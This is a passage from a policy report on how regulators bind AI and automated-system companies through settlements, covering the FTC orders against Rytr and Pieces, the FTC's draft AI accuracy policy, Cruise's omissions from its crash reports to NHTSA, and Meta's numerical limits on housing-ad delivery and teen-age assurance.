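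The FTC can act before anyone is injured if it can prove that injury is likely. It could use a developer's own records to show that the company skipped obvious tests, but it would still have to connect the missing tests to a probable harm. It filed its complaint against Rite Aid more than a decade after the facial recognition program began and about three years after the program ended. The agency is therefore more likely to win testing requirements over harms that AI products already cause to identifiable people than over rare disasters.

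The terms of a settlement can cover somewhat more than the harm that led to the case. The complaint against Rite Aid concerned facial recognition, but the testing program covered every kind of automated biometric surveillance. A regulator could extend an AI developer's duties to related risks in the same way, but a case about false accusations or misused photos would be a weak basis for requiring tests of whether a model can help build weapons.

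## Pieces Technologies and Rytr, two settlements over generative AI

In September 2024, regulators announced two settlements with generative AI companies within a week of each other. The Texas attorney general objected to Pieces Technologies' claims about its product's accuracy, and the FTC objected to how customers might use Rytr's writing tool. The Texas agreement had a five-year term. The FTC's order became final that December, but the agency canceled it a year later under new leadership.

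### An error rate for hospital notes

Pieces, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Generative AI sometimes produces false or misleading statements, called hallucinations, which could put the wrong drug in a patient's notes.

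Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The two rates are equal, and neither means much unless the reader knows what Pieces counted. If it counted errors per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors, but there could be many times more if it counted errors per sentence. A hospital would also need to know what made an error "severe" and who had checked for it.

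Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have violated" the state's deceptive practices statute, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and signed an assurance of voluntary compliance. The company said the settlement was not financial, Healthcare Dive reported.

Under the assurance, Pieces must clearly explain any accuracy metric it advertises or have an outside auditor substantiate it. The explanation must cover what the metric means and how Pieces calculated it, and the company must disclose any known risk of error, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety*. Legal Newsline reported that Pieces must also make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software.

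None of these duties sets a maximum error rate or directly requires a test. Pieces must measure something before it can explain a number it advertises, but it could avoid that duty by advertising no numbers. The duty to disclose known risks is harder to avoid, although a company that tests less will know of fewer risks.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that a five-year term "is not the norm" and that the attorney general could rescind the agreement on request after one year. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, whose "sole focus" was the hallucination rate. Paxton had said more broadly that companies selling AI for "high-risk settings" owe the public openness about its risks and limits. Another AI company reading the announcement would therefore infer broader responsibilities than Pieces says it accepted.

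### A tool that could write fake reviews

Rytr was one of five companies in the FTC's Operation AI Comply enforcement sweep, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It sold subscriptions to a writing service with a "Testimonial & Review" option, which turned a few words from the user into a detailed review. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool had "no or de minimis legitimate use." Rytr admitted no liability. The order banned it from offering any service for generating customer reviews or testimonials.

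Rytr had not posted any reviews itself. The FTC relied mainly on a theory called "means and instrumentalities," under which a company breaks Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which later canceled the settlement, identifies three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the theory:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
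- A product is deceptive by its nature.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to violate Section 5.

The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness, for offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard to their accuracy.

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented. Ferguson argued that the FTC's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since people can use any of these to write a false advertisement. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rytr sold a tool specifically for writing testimonials. But an honest customer could use that tool to draft a review and then correct it, as the FTC acknowledged in its own complaint.

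### The reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the Rytr order aside on December 22, 2025. According to Inside Privacy, this was the agency's first action under the plan.

The commissioners found that the complaint fitted none of the three situations. It did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material, and the tool had legitimate uses. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published one, or that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception. The commissioners found that the unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint identified no likely injury and offered no evidence that harm would outweigh the tool's benefits. They concluded that an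 order without a violation protected nobody, so it had no benefit to weigh against its burden on innovation.

The lack of a single published review is a serious gap in the original case. The point about knowledge is weaker, since a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews in a month is unlikely to be describing real experiences as a customer. No judge considered either point. In 2024 a majority of commissioners thought the allegations described a violation of Section 5. Different commissioners decided in 2025 that they did not, and because Rytr had settled, there were no trial findings to constrain that decision.

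The procedure was also easy. When the FTC wants to change an order on its own initiative, its rules require it to give the company notice and 30 days to answer. Rytr consented to the change and waived that right, as most companies presumably would if offered release from an order. The rule gives no similar right to consumers or competitors who might want the order to remain in force.

The part of the theory about a supplier's knowledge matters most for AI developers. It applies when the customer's own conduct violates Section 5, so it could cover a developer that knowingly served a fraud ring, but it fits poorly when someone uses a model to help build a weapon. It also gives developers a reason not to monitor their users closely, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about misuse. A developer that doesn't monitor can claim ignorance unless the FTC shows that it had reason to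 know.

### False claims about AI that did not exist

The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. When it set aside the Rytr order, it cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service, as an example of enforcement it would continue. Its later case against Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and marketing company, also concerned claims that companies had made.

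Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said it used AI to pick up conversations near phones and other smart devices and then aimed advertisements at the people talking. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. They also claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting terms of service when they downloaded apps.

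The final orders, dated August 26, 2026, last twenty years and require the three companies to pay $930,000 in total, nearly all of it from Cox. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, each company must keep any test or study in its possession that casts doubt on a claim covered by the order for five years after it last makes that claim. It must also keep records that tend to show it broke the order. If an AI developer under a similar order advertised a model as safe, it could not lawfully discard test results that suggested otherwise.

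The case also shows that the FTC still uses the "means and instrumentalities" theory after Rytr. It applied the theory to MindSift and 1010 Digital Works because they had supplied Cox with misleading sales material, which is the first of the three accepted situations. A supplier can still be liable for what its customers tell the public, at least when it provided the false statements. The FTC added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voices from people's homes without proper consent would itself have violated Section 5. The agency therefore still objects to some business practices as well as to deceptive claims, although this warning concerned the companies' own conduct, not their customers'.

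### The draft policy on steering AI answers

In July 2026 the FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed to extend the legal concept of deception in another direction. An executive order of December 2025 had required the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The draft appeared almost four months after the deadline.

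The draft assumes that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems try to give users what they ask for as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving its customers. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices." According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), ordinary hallucinations would not count as deception, but misstating how often they happen could, which is close to what Texas alleged against Pieces. Companies could avoid liability by disclosing the steering, though a disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

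The FTC concentrates on ideology, but its theory could cover any undisclosed goal that users would not expect. Safety training often works against what a user wants, as when a model is trained to refuse to explain how to make a poison. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect AI companies to argue that their systems must balance accuracy with safety and security, and that the policy could penalize "particular views about safety or fairness."

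Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026), a joint filing by three advocacy groups, explains why the line is hard to draw. After its first round of training, a model has learned patterns in language but has little practical use. Developers then train it further to answer questions and behave in particular ways, often by having people choose which of several responses they prefer. Every useful model therefore reflects its developer's choices, and the FTC has no neutral version to measure a distortion against. The groups add that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

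An open refusal would make a weak deception case, because the user can see it and most people probably expect a chatbot to decline some requests. The legal risk is greater for safeguards that work silently, such as training a model to be vague about dangerous biology without telling the user. The FTC accepts that AI systems balance several goals, but the examples the law firm Spencer Fane lists are brevity, clarity, relevance and accuracy. Adding safety to the list would remove much of the doubt. Otherwise a developer would have to rely on disclosure, and describing a hidden safeguard in detail could help people get around it.

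The draft also warns that obeying a state law does not excuse deceiving consumers, and uses Colorado's AI law as its main example. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) object that this threatens companies for following the law and that only Congress can override the states. The state laws EPIC defends include California's S.B. 53, which is hard to describe as forcing deception because it requires frontier developers to disclose more about their models.

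In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty, who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the FTC's argument for overriding state laws is half-hearted. He points out that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had changed. He reads the draft as covering claims about a model, not the model's own output, and thinks a later Commission could use the draft's broad view of implied promises for different purposes. For example, users might reasonably expect that a chatbot keeps their data secure or does not recommend products because an advertiser paid.

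He also finds the draft hard to reconcile with Ferguson's record. When the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to the Justice Department, Ferguson objected that it relied on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. That complaint is not public, but Utah, Texas and Arkansas have accused Snap of falsely presenting its chatbot as safe for children. If the FTC's complaint resembled theirs, Ferguson rejected a more conventional deception case than the one his draft describes.

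Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, now raise the constitutional objection against the draft. They argue that most chatbot answers are not commercial speech and that promises of accuracy are too vague to enforce. Encyclopedias made grander promises for a century, and in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced." They accept that the agency can act on advertising claims that are objectively disprovable and concern health. An advertised error rate for hospital notes meets both conditions, so their argument would do little to block a case like the one against Pieces.

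The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. According to the law firm BCLP (2026), even a final policy statement would normally be the least binding kind of agency guidance, but the firm still told clients to review their AI tools, algorithms and disclosures carefully. Companies may pay more attention to the draft because the FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

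### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the next Commission

The FTC's shift on AI followed a change of president, and the Supreme Court has since given presidents more control over the agency. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissal letters said their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

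Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. By six votes to three, the justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who wields it. They considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue in federal court to be executive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

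The Rytr reversal probably did not need this power, because a president's party normally holds a bare majority on such commissions, which would have been enough to cancel the order. The decision matters more for who is left to object. Ferguson's 2024 dissent supplied much of the reasoning for the reversal, and he could write it because the Commission then had members from both parties. In August 2026 it had two members, both Republicans, and three empty seats, so, as Moriarty notes, nobody from the other party could criticize its decisions or vouch for them. A future president could appoint a full Commission of allies and have it cancel the current Commission's orders just as quickly.

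Many orders survive a change of leadership. In October 2025 the business credit company Dun & Bradstreet agreed to pay $5.7 million over allegations that it had violated a 2022 order, Law360 reported. The FTC under Ferguson enforced that order although an earlier Commission had issued it. It also refused to release Scott Zuckerman from the SpyFone order, and it has defended its power to tighten Meta's order. The few cases available suggest that an order is more likely to last when it is based on a broken promise or a plain security failure, which commissioners of both parties have been willing to punish. An order that makes a developer responsible for its users' behavior is less likely to last, at least while the current commissioners' view of Section 5 prevails.

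The FTC could try to make its norms last longer by litigating more cases, but that route has become less certain. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an order the agency had issued against the software company Intuit after an in-house proceeding. According to PPC Land, the ruling does not obviously threaten negotiated settlements. The ruling may still make them harder to obtain, because a company with a better chance of winning in court has less reason to settle.

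Congress could make the FTC's decisions more stable without limiting the president's power to fire commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. Where seats are split between the parties, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the minority party. It would also make new orders harder to issue, and a president who stood to lose influence might veto the bill.

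State settlements do not depend on who controls the FTC. The Texas attorney general is elected separately from the president, and the review that ended Rytr's order did not cover the agreement with Pieces. But if Pieces described the terms correctly, one official in Texas can release the company from the agreement before the five years are over.

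## Cruise and incident reporting after a driverless-car crash

The FTC's orders against Facebook and Rite Aid required them to report data breaches to the agency, but apparently not other harm their systems did to people. Driverless-car companies have had a broader duty since 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring them to report crashes. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because it had left the worst part of a crash out of two reports. It also settled with a California regulator and with federal prosecutors.

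### The crash and what Cruise told officials

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco intersection and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software allowed it to go up to 100 feet. According to notes by the blogger Luu on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, the car stopped early because a wheel was spinning on her leg and the system classified this as a sensor fault. She was seriously injured, and Cruise later paid her $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

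A Cruise employee told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed any officials, according to the law firm's findings, which Cruise published in January 2024. The company planned to show officials a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

The plan depended on the internet connection, and on the call with NHTSA the part of the video that showed the dragging did not play. Cruise also left the dragging out of its spoken summary. There was similar trouble at a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. That afternoon San Francisco police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video several times, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise staff did not bring up the dragging themselves at any of these meetings.

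The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, got only a phone call. The analyst who took it, Ashlyn Kong, says in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), that a Cruise manager told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. She says he did not offer her a video, but Cruise employees told the law firm that the commission had declined one. Commission staff asked for the video on October 5 and received it on October 19. Five days later, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, "including the full video."

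Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of October 3. About an hour later, it filed a written report that did not mention the dragging. A paralegal filed the next required report on October 11 and also omitted the dragging, because nobody had said to add it. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

Quinn Emanuel, the firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Ten months after publishing the findings, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Findings from a company's own hired investigator may be useful, but a regulator should not treat them as conclusive.

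### The Standing General Order

NHTSA could penalize the omission under its Standing General Order, which it had issued in June 2021, two years before the crash. The order rests on a federal statute that lets the agency require any person to file reports. NHTSA serves the order on manufacturers and operators by name, and each company must then report certain crashes, whether or not it has consented or been accused of anything. By May 2026 the order covered 106 companies.

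The version in force in 2023 required a company to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and to update the report on the tenth day. If the company later learned anything important, it had to update the report again by the middle of the following month. The form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details." Cruise's report omitted the dragging, which was a post-crash detail, so it was incomplete no matter who caused the crash.

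The reporting rule made Cruise give a dated, written account that NHTSA could compare with Cruise's video. If Cruise had given only an oral briefing, the two sides could have argued indefinitely about what officials had been able to see on a faulty video call. The rule was not what first revealed the dragging, since NHTSA had the video before it had the first report, and *Forbes* published a story about the dragging on October 6.

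The statute also provides civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 of the FTC Act does not. The current maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). At that rate, one incomplete report left uncorrected from October 3 to November 3 would cost a company up to about $864,000.

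### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which someone dies, goes to the hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. Less serious crashes involving driverless cars go into monthly reports. Companies can omit some minor ones, such as those in which another vehicle hits the driverless car and causes no more than $1,000 of damage. They no longer have to file a second report on the tenth day or tell NHTSA that they had no crashes that month. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies' total reporting time will fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

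A longer first deadline makes sense if it produces more complete reports, and a company in Cruise's position would find it harder to blame omissions on haste. Dropping the ten-day report is more concerning because a company that learns something important after filing can now wait until the middle of the following month to report it.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep parts of the written narrative confidential. Cruise's omission was in the narrative. If NHTSA granted such a request, a witness or journalist who knew what had happened might not be able to tell that a report was incomplete.

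Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized the amendment for doing little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA says it checks for missing reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. In 2026 it rejected proposals to have each report independently verified, arguing that verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. This is reasonable for crashes on public roads, because other people usually see them.

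A change of government can also threaten a reporting rule. Consumer Reports noted that, according to Reuters, one of President Trump's transition teams had recommended ending the program. The White House budget office must periodically approve the collection of the reports, and the present order lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to write the reporting requirement into a regulation, which would be harder to drop.

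### The three settlements

| | California Public Utilities Commission | NHTSA | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | September 2024 | November 2024 |
| Type of settlement | Settlement of a penalty case | Consent order | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Payment | $112,500 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Duration | Cruise's original offer set no end date | Two years, with a possible third | Three years |
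| Reporting duties | Collision reports for crashes in California | Regular reports on operations, software, traffic violations and safety benchmarks | Annual reports on a safety compliance program |

The California commission set its penalty at $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had gone without a full account. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the commission asked why it should not pay $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum allowed. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, but that law applies only where no other penalty exists.

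In its January 2024 offer, Cruise (2024) proposed to send the commission three kinds of report:

- copies of its NHTSA reports on California crashes, at the same time as NHTSA received them;
- separate reports, modeled on a DMV form, on collisions in California that caused damage, injury or death while a car was operating under a DMV deployment permit;
- monthly reports on cars that staff had to retrieve after they blocked a traffic lane or stopped near a rail crossing.

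The settlement the commission approved in June also required collision reports. San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission relied on the Quinn Emanuel report instead, according to SFist.

NHTSA's consent order went much further. Cruise had to submit a plan within 60 days for improving its crash reports and revise it in response to the agency's reasonable feedback. It also had to meet NHTSA every 90 days, with General Motors attending, and submit four reports on about the same schedule:

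- **Operations:** how many cars it ran, how far they drove and whether they had a safety driver, for each zip code.
- **Software:** each significant update expected to affect how the cars drove themselves.
- **Traffic violations:** significant known violations by cars driving themselves, including those for which the police had not issued a citation.
- **Safety benchmarks:** the measurements and thresholds Cruise used to decide whether to maintain, expand or reduce its operations, and its progress toward meeting them.

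NHTSA could shorten the interval to 60 days. Cruise also had to submit a final report 90 days before the two years ended. By the time it signed, Cruise had reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all of which covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

These reports went straight to the regulator, unlike most of the assessments under Facebook's 2012 order. But NHTSA's order did not require an independent assessor to check what Cruise reported. Cruise also set its own benchmarks, although it had to agree with NHTSA on which safety measurements to report. The order required Cruise to disclose its progress toward the benchmarks but did not require it to meet them.

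Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but can take it to court only if the company breaks the agreed terms. Cruise agreed to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year to the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

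General Motors had signed a stricter agreement of this kind in 2015, after it failed to tell NHTSA about a defective switch that the company linked to 15 deaths. It had to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015). The announcement of Cruise's agreement mentions no monitor.

### What the settlements achieved

In December 2024, less than three months after Cruise signed NHTSA's order, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service. Cruise's plan for better crash reports and its first operations report had come due in late November, but the first reports on software, traffic violations and safety benchmarks were not due until late December. The order bound Cruise's parent companies and successors, so the duties remained, but NHTSA had little left to monitor.

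The largest changes at Cruise came before any of the settlements. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023, three weeks after the crash. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to update their software. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). The three settlements together cost about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise paid the pedestrian.

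The permit gave California far more leverage than the penalties did. The DMV could stop the service within weeks, before anyone had negotiated terms or proved a case at trial. The FTC does not license AI developers, so it has no permit to suspend.

There is little sign that Cruise's terms spread to other companies. In November 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* required every driverless taxi operator to report cars that got stuck, much as Cruise had offered to do in January. But the decision adopted, with changes, a staff proposal from May 2023, more than four months before the crash. Cruise may have offered early what it expected the commission to require of everyone.

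### What an FTC order over AI would lack

NHTSA's reporting duty worked against Cruise because the agency had settled the important questions in advance. An FTC consent order with an AI developer could copy some of its features more easily than others:

| Feature | Crash reporting | An FTC order over AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | A physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death | The FTC and the company would have to agree on a definition |
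| A deadline | One day in 2023, five days now for serious crashes | Easy to copy |
| A named recipient | NHTSA | The FTC |
| A statute behind the duty | NHTSA can require reports from any company and seek penalties for a first violation | Penalties for breaking the order, but only against the company that signed it |
| Evidence from outside the company | Witnesses, police reports and news stories | Often only the developer's own records |

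The definition of a reportable incident would be the hardest part to write. NHTSA defined a crash broadly and objectively so that companies would not have to decide what counted. Its reporting deadline runs from when a company hears an allegation from any source, even an unverified one. An AI developer could follow a similar rule for deaths, injuries or large financial losses that someone attributes to its model. It is harder to define a reportable event when nobody is hurt, such as when a model evades a safeguard or helps with a dangerous task. An order to report "serious" failures would leave the developer to judge what was serious, and it could fail for vagueness, as the FTC's order against LabMD did. The FTC could borrow definitions from some newer AI statutes, including California's S.B. 53.

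A definition based on injury would leave out near misses. NHTSA does not require companies to report these either, because it thinks the burden would be too great, but it can still learn a good deal from thousands of actual crashes each year. A regulator concerned about rare AI disasters would have far fewer cases to learn from, so near misses would matter more.

The lack of a general duty to report would also make the reports less useful. NHTSA can look for the same fault in reports from many companies, but an FTC consent order would produce reports from only one developer. That developer might appear more dangerous than its competitors simply because it had to disclose its failures. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports without first accusing them of anything. The FTC has mostly used that power to study particular industries, but it could be a better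 starting point for industry-wide incident reporting than a consent order.

Even with a good definition, the FTC would need a way to discover omissions. Cruise's crash happened on a city street, firefighters freed the pedestrian from under the car, and a video recorded the dragging. When an AI model fails in a private conversation or inside a developer's own systems, the developer may hold the only record. An order would therefore have to require the developer to preserve its logs and let an independent assessor compare them with its incident reports.

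## Meta's settlements over housing advertisements and teenage users

NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its progress toward safety benchmarks but not to meet them. Meta has twice agreed to numerical limits that its software must meet. In 2022 it settled with the Justice Department over differences by sex and race in who saw housing advertisements. In August 2026 it settled with 52 attorneys general over harm to teenagers and accepted limits on how often it may mistake a teenager for an adult. The states will also receive more money under the 2026 settlement if competitors come under similar rules, although no competitor signed it.

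### Who sees a housing advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a target audience, and Meta's software then decides which of those people see the ad. The Justice Department alleged that the software introduced bias at this second step, so that the people who saw a housing ad differed by sex and race from those eligible to see it. This could happen even if a landlord had aimed the ad at everyone in a city. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing, including in housing ads.

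The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Meta, charged it with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department. Meta settled in June 2022 and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty then available under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. That sum was trivial for Meta, so the settlement's value depended on the changes it required. Meta stopped using a tool that showed housing ads to people who "look like" other users, the Justice Department (2023) reported. It also stopped offering housing advertisers any targeting options related to characteristics the Act protects, and it built a system named in the settlement as the Variance Reduction System.

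While an ad is running, the system compares the people who have seen it so far with a sample of the eligible audience. If the two groups differ, the system changes how strongly the ad competes for space on different users' screens. Meta has no record of each user's race, so it estimates race from surnames and neighborhoods.

"Variance" is the gap between the two audiences. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's results, calculated it using earth mover's distance, the share of one distribution that would have to move for it to match the other. Suppose women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but receive 60 percent of an ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen). The variance is 10 percent because a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

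With more than two groups, a single variance figure can hide large shortfalls for smaller groups. Suppose the eligible audience is 60 percent White, 20 percent Black, 15 percent Hispanic and 5 percent Asian, and the impressions divide 68, 15, 13 and 4. If shifts between any two groups count equally, the variance is only 8 percent, yet Black users received a quarter fewer impressions than their share of the audience would predict. An ad that no Asian user saw could have a variance of 5 percent.

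Meta and the U.S. government agreed on the targets in January 2023, after Meta had built the system, rather than in the 2022 settlement itself. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads measured by sex, and for 81.0 percent measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The government said in a letter to the judge that because the parties had agreed on targets, the settlement would run for an extended term, until June 27, 2026.

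Other regulators could copy this sequence when nobody yet knows what performance is achievable. Its disadvantage is that the company helps choose the target after seeing how well its own system performs.

### What the reviewer and outside researchers found

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Meta had to file compliance reports, each covering about four months, and Guidehouse had to verify them. The court had the final say in any dispute about what information Meta had to hand over.

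Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met the targets for both sex and estimated race from January 10 to April 30, 2023, the first period it reviewed. It reached the same conclusion for January to April 2024. To do so, Guidehouse examined how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race, added up impressions and computed the variance.

This was a better test than PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy program, in which management had supplied the criteria. Here the government had agreed to numerical targets that each ad either met or missed. But Guidehouse depended on Meta for the data. It had no disaggregated records for September to December 2023, so it used totals that Meta provided for each ad and supplemented them with a synthetic dataset representing ten days of ad delivery. A reviewer working from a company's totals can check its arithmetic but is less likely to notice if the totals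 are wrong.

Researchers outside the settlement tested the system with real ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers designed an alternative that lowered costs and showed ads to more people in every group, so fairness did not require the extra cost.

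They also found three weaknesses in the terms, all of which would have allowed Meta to meet the targets without giving people much better access to housing ads:

- **The terms count impressions, not people.** If 100 men see an ad once and 20 women see it five times each, the impressions are equal but five times as many men have seen the ad.
- **Meta can level down.** It can close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group instead of more people in the other one.
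- **Meta can apply the system only to small advertisers.** The Justice Department expected it to operate on all housing ads. But a target expressed as a share of ads gives one that appeared a few hundred times the same weight as one that appeared a million times.

Guidehouse's job was to verify that Meta met the agreed numbers, so its favorable reports do not establish whether discrimination had fallen. This does not mean that Meta exploited the gaps. Meta's duty under the settlement to meet those numbers ended when the settlement expired in June 2026.

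### The judgment of August 2026

Two months later, Meta accepted numerical terms in a much larger case, which a group of states had filed in October 2023. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states alleged that Meta had violated state consumer protection laws by misleading the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram and ignoring the risks to young people's mental and physical health. They also alleged that Meta had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data from children under 13. Meta disputed all of these allegations.

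California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the case to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, reports that Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers 52 jurisdictions, including every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas, as well as the District of Columbia and four territories. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a coalition of 51.

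Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on August 26, the day the parties requested it, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Before entering such a judgment, a judge must find that its terms are fair and violate neither law nor public policy. The parties told her they had negotiated for more than two years with the help of technical experts. That is good evidence of serious bargaining, but her approval does not mean she examined whether each limit was right.

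Most of the obligations last ten years. Except for messaging, teenagers by default cannot use Facebook or Instagram between midnight and 6 a.m., or for more than two hours a day across both. Videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count toward the two hours. Meta must silence notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and block filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. It must also offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow.

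These limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. It previously let people state their own date of birth when they signed up.

### How many teenagers can pass as adults

Within a year of the effective date, Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating jurisdictions. It can license a method from another company or develop its own. Anyone who opens an account and has not gone through age assurance after 14 days gets a teenager's account, whatever age they gave.

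The judgment limits what it calls the false positive rate, which is the share of minors whom a method wrongly classifies as adults. The limits are stricter for younger teenagers and, at first, for commercial methods. EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement* (2026), a detailed critique by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reproduces the clause. EFF's own summary gives 3 percent as the final limit for all methods at ages 13 to 15, but the clause allows Meta's own methods 5 percent. For 10,000 teenagers in each age group, the ceilings work out as follows:

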